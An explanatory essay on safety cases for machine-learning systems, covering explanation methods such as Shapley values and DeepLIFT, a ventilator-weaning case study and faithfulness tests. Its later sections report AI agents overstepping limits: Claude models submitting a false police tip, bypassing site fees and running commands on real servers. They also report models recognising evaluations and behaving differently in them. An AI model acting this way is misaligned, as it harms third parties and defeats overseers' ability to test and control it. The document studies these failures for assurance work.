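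The classification also helps to find remedies. Burton and Herd apply it to a network for recognising pedestrians and judge that developers' incomplete understanding of what makes something a pedestrian could cause severe uncertainty, or even ignorance, at level 4. They suggest requiring the system to detect every obstacle instead, human or not, which removes the need to define a pedestrian. Developers could also restrict the environment, or start with a limited deployment and widen it as evidence accumulates. For level 3, where the properties the team measures may not be the ones that matter for safety, Burton and Herd recommend analysing test failures to learn their causes.

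Burton and Herd are fairly pessimistic about what this can achieve. They think developers may eventually make a convincing safety case when the environment is uncertain but the system is well understood, or when the system is opaque but the task is simple and well defined, as with ACAS Xu. When the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing case inconceivable with current methods. A neural network that looks for pedestrians on ordinary streets comes close to this. Its developers can make the environment less uncertain by restricting where the car may drive, or try to understand the network better.

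## Understandability: explanations of a trained component as safety evidence

The assessor's last question about the braking detector was how it works. Developers can make this easier to answer by training a model simple enough for people to follow, or by training whichever model performs best and using a separate method to explain it afterwards.

### Simple models and post-hoc explanations

A short decision tree needs no separate explanation, because anyone can trace the path from an input to an output. Nobody can do that with a network of several million parameters, so its developers need post-hoc explanations, which other methods produce after training. The important difference for a safety case is fidelity, because a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the network, while the path traced through a tree is the tree's actual computation.

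Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as the detector's report on a single frame. A global explanation covers the whole model, such as which features it relies on across all frames. Developers often combine many local explanations into a global picture, but a small sample can mislead them. For example, a model may rely on a shortcut, which is a feature that merely happens to accompany the right answer in the training data, like the snow behind the wolves. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that a model may use the same shortcut every time even though some explanations don't show it.

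The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that only simple models should be used for high-stakes decisions. But McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, see a trade-off between simplicity and performance, because a simple model may perform too badly to do the job. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, recommend the simple model wherever it performs about as well. This advice hardly helps the makers of the braking detector, since small decision trees and linear models do badly on raw camera images.

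### How an attribution method assigns weight to inputs

The most common post-hoc explanations are attributions, which give each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Many of them use Shapley values, a 1953 idea from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In an attribution, the inputs are the players and the model's output is the winnings.

Suppose the detector reports a person on a zebra crossing with a confidence of 0.90, and an engineer wants to know how much of this comes from the person and how much from the crossing. The engineer covers one or both with grey and runs the detector again:

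| Visible in the frame | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Person only | 0.40 |
| Crossing only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If the engineer uncovers the person first, the person adds 0.30 and the crossing then adds 0.50. If the engineer uncovers the crossing first, the crossing adds 0.20 and the person then adds 0.60. The Shapley value is the average over both orders, which is 0.45 for the person and 0.35 for the crossing. These sum to 0.80, exactly the difference between the full frame and the fully covered one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this property completeness.

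With $n$ inputs, the average runs over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(S_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i}) \right]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are visible, and $S_{\pi,i}$ contains the inputs that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Computing the values exactly requires the output for all $2^n$ combinations of inputs, or about 34 million for 25 inputs. SHAP, a popular set of tools, therefore estimates the values. One version fits a weighted linear model to a sample of the combinations.

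A value of 0.35 for the crossing should worry the engineer, because people also cross elsewhere. But the value depends on what the engineer uses to cover the hidden parts of the image. Suppose the engineer covers the crossing with plain asphalt instead of grey, and the network's confidence with only the person visible is 0.70. The values then become 0.60 for the person and 0.20 for the crossing. Both calculations are correct, but a grey patch across a road is unusual, and part of the original drop may have been the network's response to the patch. A safety case that includes an attribution should therefore state what replaced the hidden inputs.

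Another method, DeepLIFT, doesn't need all these runs. It compares each neuron's activity on the real input with its activity on a chosen reference input, and traces the differences back to the inputs. Its results also depend on the choice of reference.

### Advising when to take a patient off a ventilator

Jia and colleagues worked through a complete example with a model for intensive care. Patients who can't breathe unaided have a tube in the windpipe that connects them to a ventilator. Doctors who remove the tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of pneumonia. The model uses 25 features of the patient and the treatment to predict whether the patient will be ready to come off the ventilator in the next hour, and the safety requirement is that this prediction is timely. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database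 of intensive-care records. McDermid and colleagues describe the same application and report that 1,839 admissions were used for training, 229 for tuning and 231 for testing.

The team first compared six kinds of model by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A convolutional neural network scored 0.923. Logistic regression, the best of the simple models, scored 0.827, and a decision tree scored 0.808. The team chose the network and accepted that it would need post-hoc explanations.

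The training data then raised a question. Some patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors had removed it too early, and a model trained on these cases might learn to repeat the mistake. The team trained one network with these patients and one without, and the accuracy changed only slightly. They then picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without the failed removals correctly advised keeping the tube in, while the other advised taking it out. To investigate, the team used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test case would change if training gave slightly more weight to an example $z$:

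$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z)$$

$\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means the example makes the prediction worse. Three of the 15 most harmful examples came from patients whose tube removal had failed, and the most influential examples from such patients were more often harmful than helpful. The team left these patients out of the training data.

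The evidence for that decision is fairly weak. It concerns one test patient, and three out of 15 is an unusually high share only if failed removals make up much less than a fifth of the training data. Once in use, the network will also have to advise on such patients, whether or not it was trained on them.

Next, the team used DeepLIFT to find which features the chosen network relied on, with the lowest value of each feature as the reference. They averaged the results over the dataset to get a global explanation. The five most important features were how sedated the patient was, the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode, and two measures of airway pressure. These agreed with published evidence, including a checklist for weaning patients, and with clinicians' judgement. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero, as the team had expected. But an average near zero doesn't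 prove that the network ignored a feature, because positive and negative contributions can cancel out.

McDermid and colleagues also used DeepLIFT to compare the convolutional network with another deep network. The two had similar test scores, with accuracies of 86.5% and 87.1% and AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.94. But DeepLIFT showed that the second network gave more weight to age and gender, and less to the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode, which a clinician would normally consider. A regulator who saw only the scores would have had no reason to prefer either network. McDermid and colleagues add that ignoring gender doesn't necessarily make a network less biased, since hiding such characteristics from a model rarely removes the risk of bias.

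Finally, Jia and colleagues tested robustness with counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an input that change the output. For a 78-year-old woman, the network gave a score of 0.93 for continuing ventilation, where anything above 0.5 means "continue". A search tool produced three counterfactuals for her record, with scores of 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. In all three, the changes included a successful trial of breathing unaided, a lower pressure setting and a different ventilator mode. The smallest altered five features, which the team took as a sign of robustness for this patient.

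Finding a change to five features that flips the prediction doesn't rule out a flip with four or fewer. A robustness claim needs proof that no smaller change flips the prediction, which is the kind of proof a network verifier provides.

The safety argument, in Goal Structuring Notation, uses the results as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The data are relevant, complete, accurate, balanced and in the right format | None in this study | The whole claim |
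| The choice of algorithm weighs performance against explainability | Comparison of six models | Nothing marked |
| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influential training examples | Other choices, such as training parameters |
| The software is correct and reliable | None in this study | The whole claim |
| The model performs well | AUROC | Nothing marked |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Many more patients |
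| The model relies on clinically valid factors | DeepLIFT scores, published evidence and clinicians' review | Nothing marked |

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are a valuable part of the safety case but can't assure safety by themselves. Their evidence would not justify using the network on patients, which would often require clinical trials as well. Explanations are insufficient partly because they only describe what a model does. DeepLIFT can show that the network relies on sedation, but clinicians have to judge whether it should. The developers also have to produce new explanations whenever they update the model.

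McDermid and colleagues expect explanations to become more important in safety cases. They doubt that learned systems will ever be checked as rigorously as the standards for conventional software require, and they see showing how a machine makes its decisions as one way to compensate.

### Ward and Habli's argument pattern

In the ventilator argument, the claims about robustness and clinical factors each include a sub-claim that the team chose a reasonable explanation method. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a general pattern for justifying such choices. Developers first ask why the project needs interpretability. They then make the top claim that the model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context, and divide it into claims about method, context and format.

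Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system for diagnosing retinal disease. One network turns a scan of the eye into a map of its tissues, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. The table also includes a hypothetical use of the pattern, to investigate a crash in which the braking detector missed a person.

| Claim | Retinal system | Braking detector after a crash |
|---|---|---|
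| The method gives the right type of explanation | Clinicians can follow the system's steps, though not the workings of either network | An explanation of one output: why the detector missed this person |
| The explanation is faithful enough | The steps shown are the steps the system takes | Altering the regions it names changes the output as it predicts |
| It comes at the right time | With every diagnosis | After the crash, from stored frames |
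| It is available in the right setting | The clinic | A laboratory with a copy of the network |
| It reaches the right audience | Retinal clinicians | Crash investigators |
| It has the right format | A tissue map, which clinicians already use | Marked frames, with the values and the baseline |

To show that an explanation is adequate, developers need evidence that it satisfies its audience, is faithful to the model and is relevant. Ward and Habli insist on distinguishing these criteria, because an explanation can convince people without being accurate.

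Because the retinal system bases its diagnosis on a tissue map, a clinician who finds an error in the map has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. A correct map is less informative, because the second network may still misread it. The pattern also leaves developers to decide what "sufficiently" and "faithful enough" mean, and it supports a claim about interpretability, not safety. A braking detector that couldn't find people away from crossings would be dangerous, but every claim in the table could still hold if the explanations showed this flaw clearly and accurately.

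### What explanations can do in a safety case

*Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance page from the York programme, lists nine possible benefits of interpretability, from finding a model's weaknesses to understanding accidents. How faithful an explanation must be depends on which of these benefits it is meant to provide.

Errors in explanations do the least harm when the explanations are used to find faults. If a heatmap suggests that the braking detector relies on zebra crossings, the team can film the same people away from crossings and count how many the detector misses. If the heatmap was wrong, the team has lost a few days. But if the safety case cites a heatmap as evidence that the detector relies on the shape of a person, an error in the heatmap puts a false claim in the safety case.

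Some faults don't show up in heatmaps. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to distinguish sheep from cows by an artificial patch that marked the sheep in its training images. It then often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. A heatmap of such an image couldn't reveal the cause, because the patch wasn't in the image, but tracing the error back to the training images did. An explanation also helps only if people can recognise the shortcut it shows. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that networks can tell a patient's sex and race from a brain scan, while clinicians generally can't identify the features involved.

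Explanations can also support requirements. When nobody can write a full specification, experts can look at what the model relies on and judge whether it makes sense, as the clinicians did with the ventilator network. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes where to include such evidence under DCB0129, a clinical safety standard for suppliers to England's health service. Under this proposal, risks found in early analyses of the model go into the hazard log, explanations of individual cases support validation, and monitoring after deployment checks that the explanations remain stable.

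Explanations are hardest to replace with testing when a safety case must justify the step from test results to performance in use. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so they often contain the same shortcuts. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains, a model that relies on a shortcut can score well in testing and fail in a new environment. If most of the braking detector's test encounters took place at crossings, another 30,000 encounters from the same streets wouldn't expose a reliance on crossings. Evidence that the detector responds to people and ignores crossings would give a reviewer a reason to expect similar results on other streets. One method for finding shortcuts, SpRAy, groups the heatmaps of many images, so the frames in which the crossing mattered most might form their own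 cluster.

Accident investigation has different requirements. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, derived 19 criteria for evidence from AMLAS and three automotive standards, and asked which types of explanation could meet them even in principle. One criterion is a directed chain of causes from a triggering condition to the dangerous behaviour. SHAP can't meet it, however accurate its output, because it produces a ranked list with no direction. The researchers scored SHAP as fully meeting four criteria and failing nine, and structural causal models as fully meeting 16 and failing none. Causal methods had a clear advantage in identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents. However, the researchers did the scoring themselves, and they interpreted "causal" more strictly than the standards require.

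They then tested three methods on 1,996 real driving clips with added disturbances such as fog or changes in brightness. In one failure, a change in brightness shifted the car's predicted path by 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness only eighth among the causes. In similar failures, SHAP put the real disturbance in its top five 53% of the time. The causal model they fitted to the data found effects for only three of the seven types of disturbance. An attempt to diagnose causes from the system's later signals was right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common cause. A causal model is the right kind of explanation for an investigation, but investigators would still need evidence that the model is correct.

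### Tests of faithfulness

Rudin argues that every post-hoc explanation must be wrong, because one that was completely faithful to the model would equal the model, and nobody would need the model itself. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, reply that approximations can still help people understand a system, as idealised models do in science. A narrower reply is that an explanation can leave out most of a model and still be right about the part it covers. For example, "Covering the crossing with grey lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.40" is exactly true, though it describes only one frame. The claims an explanation makes need to be tested for accuracy.

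Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common tests. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its answer on input $x$, and $R$ the set of inputs that the explanation names as important:

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(\text{all but } R)$$

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\text{predicted change} - \text{actual change}\big)^2\right]$$

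A low sufficiency score is good because it means the named inputs are enough to produce the output, and a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the output depends on them. Infidelity applies to attributions and should be low. In the zebra-crossing example with grey covering, the Shapley values predict that hiding the crossing will lower the confidence by 0.35 and hiding the person will lower it by 0.45, but the actual drops are 0.50 and 0.60. Hiding both lowers it by 0.80, as predicted. If the three changes count equally, the infidelity is 0.015. So even exact Shapley values don't predict every change correctly when inputs work together.

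The tests can also contradict each other. Suppose the detector can recognise someone from either the head or the legs, and two explanations of a 0.90 confidence name different regions:

| Region named | Confidence with only this region | Sufficiency | Confidence without it | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Road surface | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

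The head is the better explanation by sufficiency, but the road surface is better by comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three tests can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, and that people have to justify their choice of test by what they need the explanation for. An engineer studying ghost braking wants to know what is enough to trigger a false report, so sufficiency is the more suitable test. Comprehensiveness is more useful to an investigator asking what the detector couldn't do without.

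Such disagreements occur in practice. *DeepFaith* (2025) applies ten tests to explanations of networks that classify medical images. On one network, simple saliency maps scored 0.004 on infidelity, much better than Kernel SHAP's 0.038. But their average rank across all ten tests was worse, at 13.2 compared with 4.2 for Kernel SHAP. A developer could make either method look better by choosing which single test to report.

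The scores also depend on how inputs are hidden. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), Kernel SHAP and a similar method, LIME, did better than random explanations of a text model's decisions. But on one task, Kernel SHAP's comprehensiveness fell from 0.658 to 0.584 when a placeholder replaced the removed words.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting a shortcut, so that they know what a model relies on. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trains image models with shortcuts of increasing strength. As a model comes to rely on the shortcut, a faithful explanation method should give less weight to the real content of the images. None of the three variants of one established method did so consistently on both datasets, while the paper's own method did. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) intervened directly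 on a language model's internal features and found that SHAP's importance scores correlated only weakly with the measured effects, at about 0.26, and gave almost no information about the direction of those effects.

### Convincing explanations of wrong outputs

Unfaithful explanations do more damage when people can't spot them. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which post-hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. They also cite evidence that explanations can increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people handled a model's wrong predictions best under the conditions they trusted least.

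Doctors may also fail to use explanations to catch an AI's mistakes. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, 19 intensive-care physicians made prescribing decisions in a simulated ward before and after seeing an AI recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe and was accompanied by four types of explanation. The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't pay noticeably more attention to the explanations, which might have helped them see what was wrong. How useful they said the explanations were didn't correlate with how much they looked at them.

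Other results are more encouraging. Hatherley and colleagues point to a study in which radiologists who saw saliency maps along with an AI's output identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately than those who saw the output alone. Those who saw the maps were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, wrong predictions lowered clinicians' confidence by an average of 0.154 with an explanation and 0.056 without one, but the uncertainties were large.

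*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attributions often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions was unclear. Explanations that used similar cases or medical concepts had better results in several studies, though the reviewers call the evidence methodologically fragile. How an explanation is designed may matter as much as the method used to produce it. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* recommends explanations that direct radiologists back to the original image so they can check the AI's answer themselves.

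### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Even a faithful explanation may not help its reader foresee what the model will do. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 people and explanations of known accuracy. Participants saw a wavy line and had to predict whether an AI would put it in class A or class B. Each line contained either a peak that signified class A or a valley that signified class B, surrounded by random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap marked the part that determined the class. For some groups, the researchers shifted the marking so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the right region. Participants had 20 practice trials with feedback and then 20 test trials without it.

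| Overlap with the right region | Participants | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | not stated |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 37% |

People who saw the two least accurate kinds of heatmap barely beat the 50% expected from guessing, yet more than a third of them believed they understood the AI. The difference between 100% and 85% accurate heatmaps was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could state the rule; nine described a wrong one and two described none.

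The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a bad heatmap is worse than none. The participants were not engineers who knew the system. More importantly for safety, the simulated AI never made a mistake, so nobody had to predict an error. Studies that looked at errors or accuracy have had mixed results. *Perceived System Predictability* cites one in which explanations helped people judge whether a model's stock-price predictions were correct, and another in which implausible explanations made people underestimate an image classifier's accuracy. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several more in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether it was right or wrong.

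## General-purpose models under the three goals

The braking detector has one task, and its makers can at least try to list the conditions in which it works. There is no such list for a large language model, which its developer trains first to predict text and then to answer questions and write software. With tools such as a web browser, it can also act as an agent and carry out a task over many steps. An assessor can still ask where the model works, what it will do and how it works, but developers need different evidence to answer.

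### Stating limits without a fixed task

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) separates "downstream" safety, which engineers judge in a context of use, from "upstream" safety, which they judge for the model apart from any one application. A hospital that uses a language model only to summarise discharge letters is downstream. It can declare a domain much as a carmaker does, by listing the kinds of letter, the languages and the staff who check the summaries. The model's developer is upstream and has many kinds of customer, so it looks at more general properties, such as whether the model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Evidence about those properties is of little help in judging whether the model summarises discharge letters safely. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), also from York, therefore builds the safety case around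 the whole system, whether the AI inside it is narrow or general-purpose.

A developer still has to write a scope for the model itself. Buhl and colleagues want the scope to describe the model, its safeguards and who can access it, and to state which later changes would require a new safety case, how long the case stays valid, and which uses it excludes. In their sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff. The sketch allows a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and in the software around the model. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer needs a new case.

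Such a scope restricts access much better than it restricts use. A light sensor can switch the braking detector off at dusk, but no sensor can enforce "not for medical diagnosis", because a user may mention a rash halfway through a conversation about a holiday. The developer has to train the model, or a separate classifier, to recognise medical questions. A separate classifier would also be a learned component whose competence region nobody chose.

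Developers have often avoided this problem with what safety researchers call an inability argument, which claims that the model isn't capable of causing serious harm. The developer picks capabilities that would make serious harm possible, sets a threshold for each, and tests whether the model reaches it. If the model can't help anyone build a weapon, it matters less what people ask it. But the tests measure only what the testers managed to get the model to do, and someone with better tools may get it to do more.

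Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to expire as models improved, and for some risks they have. OpenAI placed its November 2026 models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to the system card (OpenAI's published report on the models' tests and safeguards) quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). For cyberattacks, OpenAI now has to argue that its safeguards work or that the models won't misuse their capabilities.

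Another way to get a manageable scope is to argue about one kind of harm, or one stage of a model's life, at a time. Anthropic argued in a 2025 pilot report that its Claude models posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report excluded deliberate misuse by people and lesser faults such as flattering users. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's 2026 guidelines for safety cases cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Both limits are clear and easy to check, but they also mean that a reader can't add up a few such cases and conclude that the model is safe.

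Many companies describe their remaining controls as "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a white paper on the subject by York researchers, raises the possibility that the term makes the job sound simpler than it is. Engineers survey a road before putting a barrier along a bend, so they know where the edge is. Nobody has mapped the limits of what a language model can do safely, and those limits are uneven. A model may answer a difficult tax question correctly and then make a mistake in an easier one, and a small change of wording can affect whether it handles a request safely. Developers can put guardrails where they have found failures, but undiscovered failures remain. The York researchers look to safety engineering for more specific controls than the metaphor suggests.

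### Agents that went outside their scope

In October 2026 Anthropic gave an unusually concrete picture of what happens when an agent's scope is incomplete or badly enforced. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models doing things on real websites that nobody had intended, some of them on sites run by US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives details of several cases:

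| What happened | The intended limit | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | No logging in, no sharing of personal information | The instructions didn't rule out submitting forms |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted other forms several times | Stop before the final submission | The model expected one more confirmation page |
| An unreleased model submitted a real government form | Work on a practice copy | The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident |
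| Claude Mythos 5 read a state agency's database without paying | A fee for access | The agency's public dashboard gave every visitor a working access token |
| Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server | Use the public analysis tool | The tool returned an error, and the server had a security flaw |

These failures need different remedies. The murder tip came from a gap in the declared domain, like a driving domain that omits people pushing bicycles. Claude had been asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen pages. It wrote that the sender remembered someone matching a description, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. A rule against submitting forms would have covered this case. In the other evaluation, the same model had such a rule and broke it because it misjudged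 which click was final. The scope was adequate there, but the model didn't notice that it had reached the limit.

Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is hard to fix by improving a list of foreseen conditions, because an agent that searches for ways to finish its task will tend to find the routes its developers forgot. It will therefore explore untested parts of its environment more often than it would by chance. A pedestrian detector also meets conditions that its makers overlooked, but it doesn't search for them.

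Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, but did not know where it came from until Anthropic told them. Claude sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September. A monitor that detects an exit from the domain after ten weeks can help improve the next version, but it can't trigger a safe response. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is a cruder limit than any list of forbidden actions but much easier to check.

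A physical limit works only if someone has set it up correctly. In four earlier incidents, Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic found the incidents. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three and missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as severe.

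### Forecasting rare behaviour

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so even the developer can't predict an exact answer. A safety case can instead use a forecast of how often the model will do something harmful, but this is demanding when the model is used so many times. If testers see no harmful answer in 30,000 conversations, they can use the $3/n$ rule to claim a rate below one in 10,000. At a rate of one in 10,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce 10,000 harmful ones daily.

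In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues get more information from a small test by estimating the probability $p$ that a query would produce the bad behaviour, even when $p$ is tiny. Most testers record only whether the behaviour occurred. If the behaviour is one particular text, a single run is enough, because the model assigns a probability to each successive word and multiplying these gives $p$. For a broader behaviour, they have to sample many answers to the same query.

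Large-scale use is dangerous mainly because of the few queries with the highest $p$. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score and use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events. Among the highest scores, the share $S$ of queries above a given score falls off exponentially:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p), \qquad \ln S(\psi) \approx b - a\psi$$

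The highest score among $n$ queries should be roughly where $S = 1/n$, which gives

$$\psi_{\max}(n) \approx \frac{b + \ln n}{a}$$

So the highest score rises by the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 test queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, and it should fall by another third with each further factor of ten:

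| Number of queries | Chance of the behaviour for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues could forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and making power-seeking choices for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

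The forecast assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. This assumption fails when a user rewords a request until it works, and it may fail when an agent visits a website unlike any in the test. The forecast also extends a straight line beyond the test data, and the sample may not include a kind of query that makes up one in a million.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compares two families of methods for estimating how likely small models are to produce outputs too rare to find by ordinary sampling. One searches for inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects the estimate for having favoured those inputs. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates from it. Both did better than ordinary sampling, but the input search did better than the extrapolation, so access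 to a model's internals doesn't automatically give the best forecast.

Developers can measure how often a model already in use misbehaves. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automatic monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions and being clearly dishonest in less than 0.0002%. The second figure is two in a million, so a test would need about 1.5 million completions without a single case to support it. These rates describe past behaviour rather than forecast future behaviour, and they include only what the monitor detected. They also depend heavily on the setting. In tests where evaluators wrote the beginning of the model's response, the same model took destructive actions 18% to 25% of the time.

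### Why behaviour in tests may not match behaviour in use

The braking detector has some of the same mismatch, since it can pass a test in dry weather and then be used for a month in the rain. Testers of language models often create extreme conditions on purpose. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills, it deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. This rate is good evidence about hacking exercises with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards, but almost no evidence about how often the model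 oversteps when someone asks it to tidy a spreadsheet.

Unlike the pedestrian detector, a language model can also recognise a test. In a November 2026 OpenAI study, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI examined. These figures come from *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a survey of recent findings in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

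Recognition matters if it changes behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks when it suspects a test and 20 times in 10,000 when it doesn't. If it suspects 80% of tests and 10% of real tasks, its rate is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 20 = 4.8 \quad \text{per 10,000 in testing}$$

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18.1 \quad \text{per 10,000 in use}$$

More tests of the same kind would only measure the 4.8 more precisely. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a model may voice suspicion and still behave as it otherwise would, or recognise a test without saying so. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of this awareness than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, so the trend is unfavourable for testers. OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to track test awareness during training and to set a level at which training stops.

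One remedy is to build tests from real use. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI researchers took past conversations with users, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. The model gets the same kind of input in testing as it will after release. This method is harder to use with agents, because a replayed session can't show how a live website would have responded to a different click.

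The cybersecurity incidents show that a model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Claude had been told that everything around it was simulated, so a tester who saw it attack a system might have attributed the behaviour to the exercise, but the systems were real. A safety case that excuses misconduct in tests because the model identified them as tests needs some reason to think the model will always distinguish tests from real use.

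### Finding and changing internal features

If a model's behaviour in tests may not be a reliable guide, developers can try to look at what happens inside it, using methods from a field called mechanistic interpretability. As a model processes each word, its layers produce long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model stores many more concepts than it has numbers and spreads each concept across many of them.

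A common way to separate the concepts is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector $a$ as a combination of a few "features" out of a very large dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first part of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat{a}$, and the second rewards using few features at a time. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the model's activations. To work out what a direction stands for, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts have in common.

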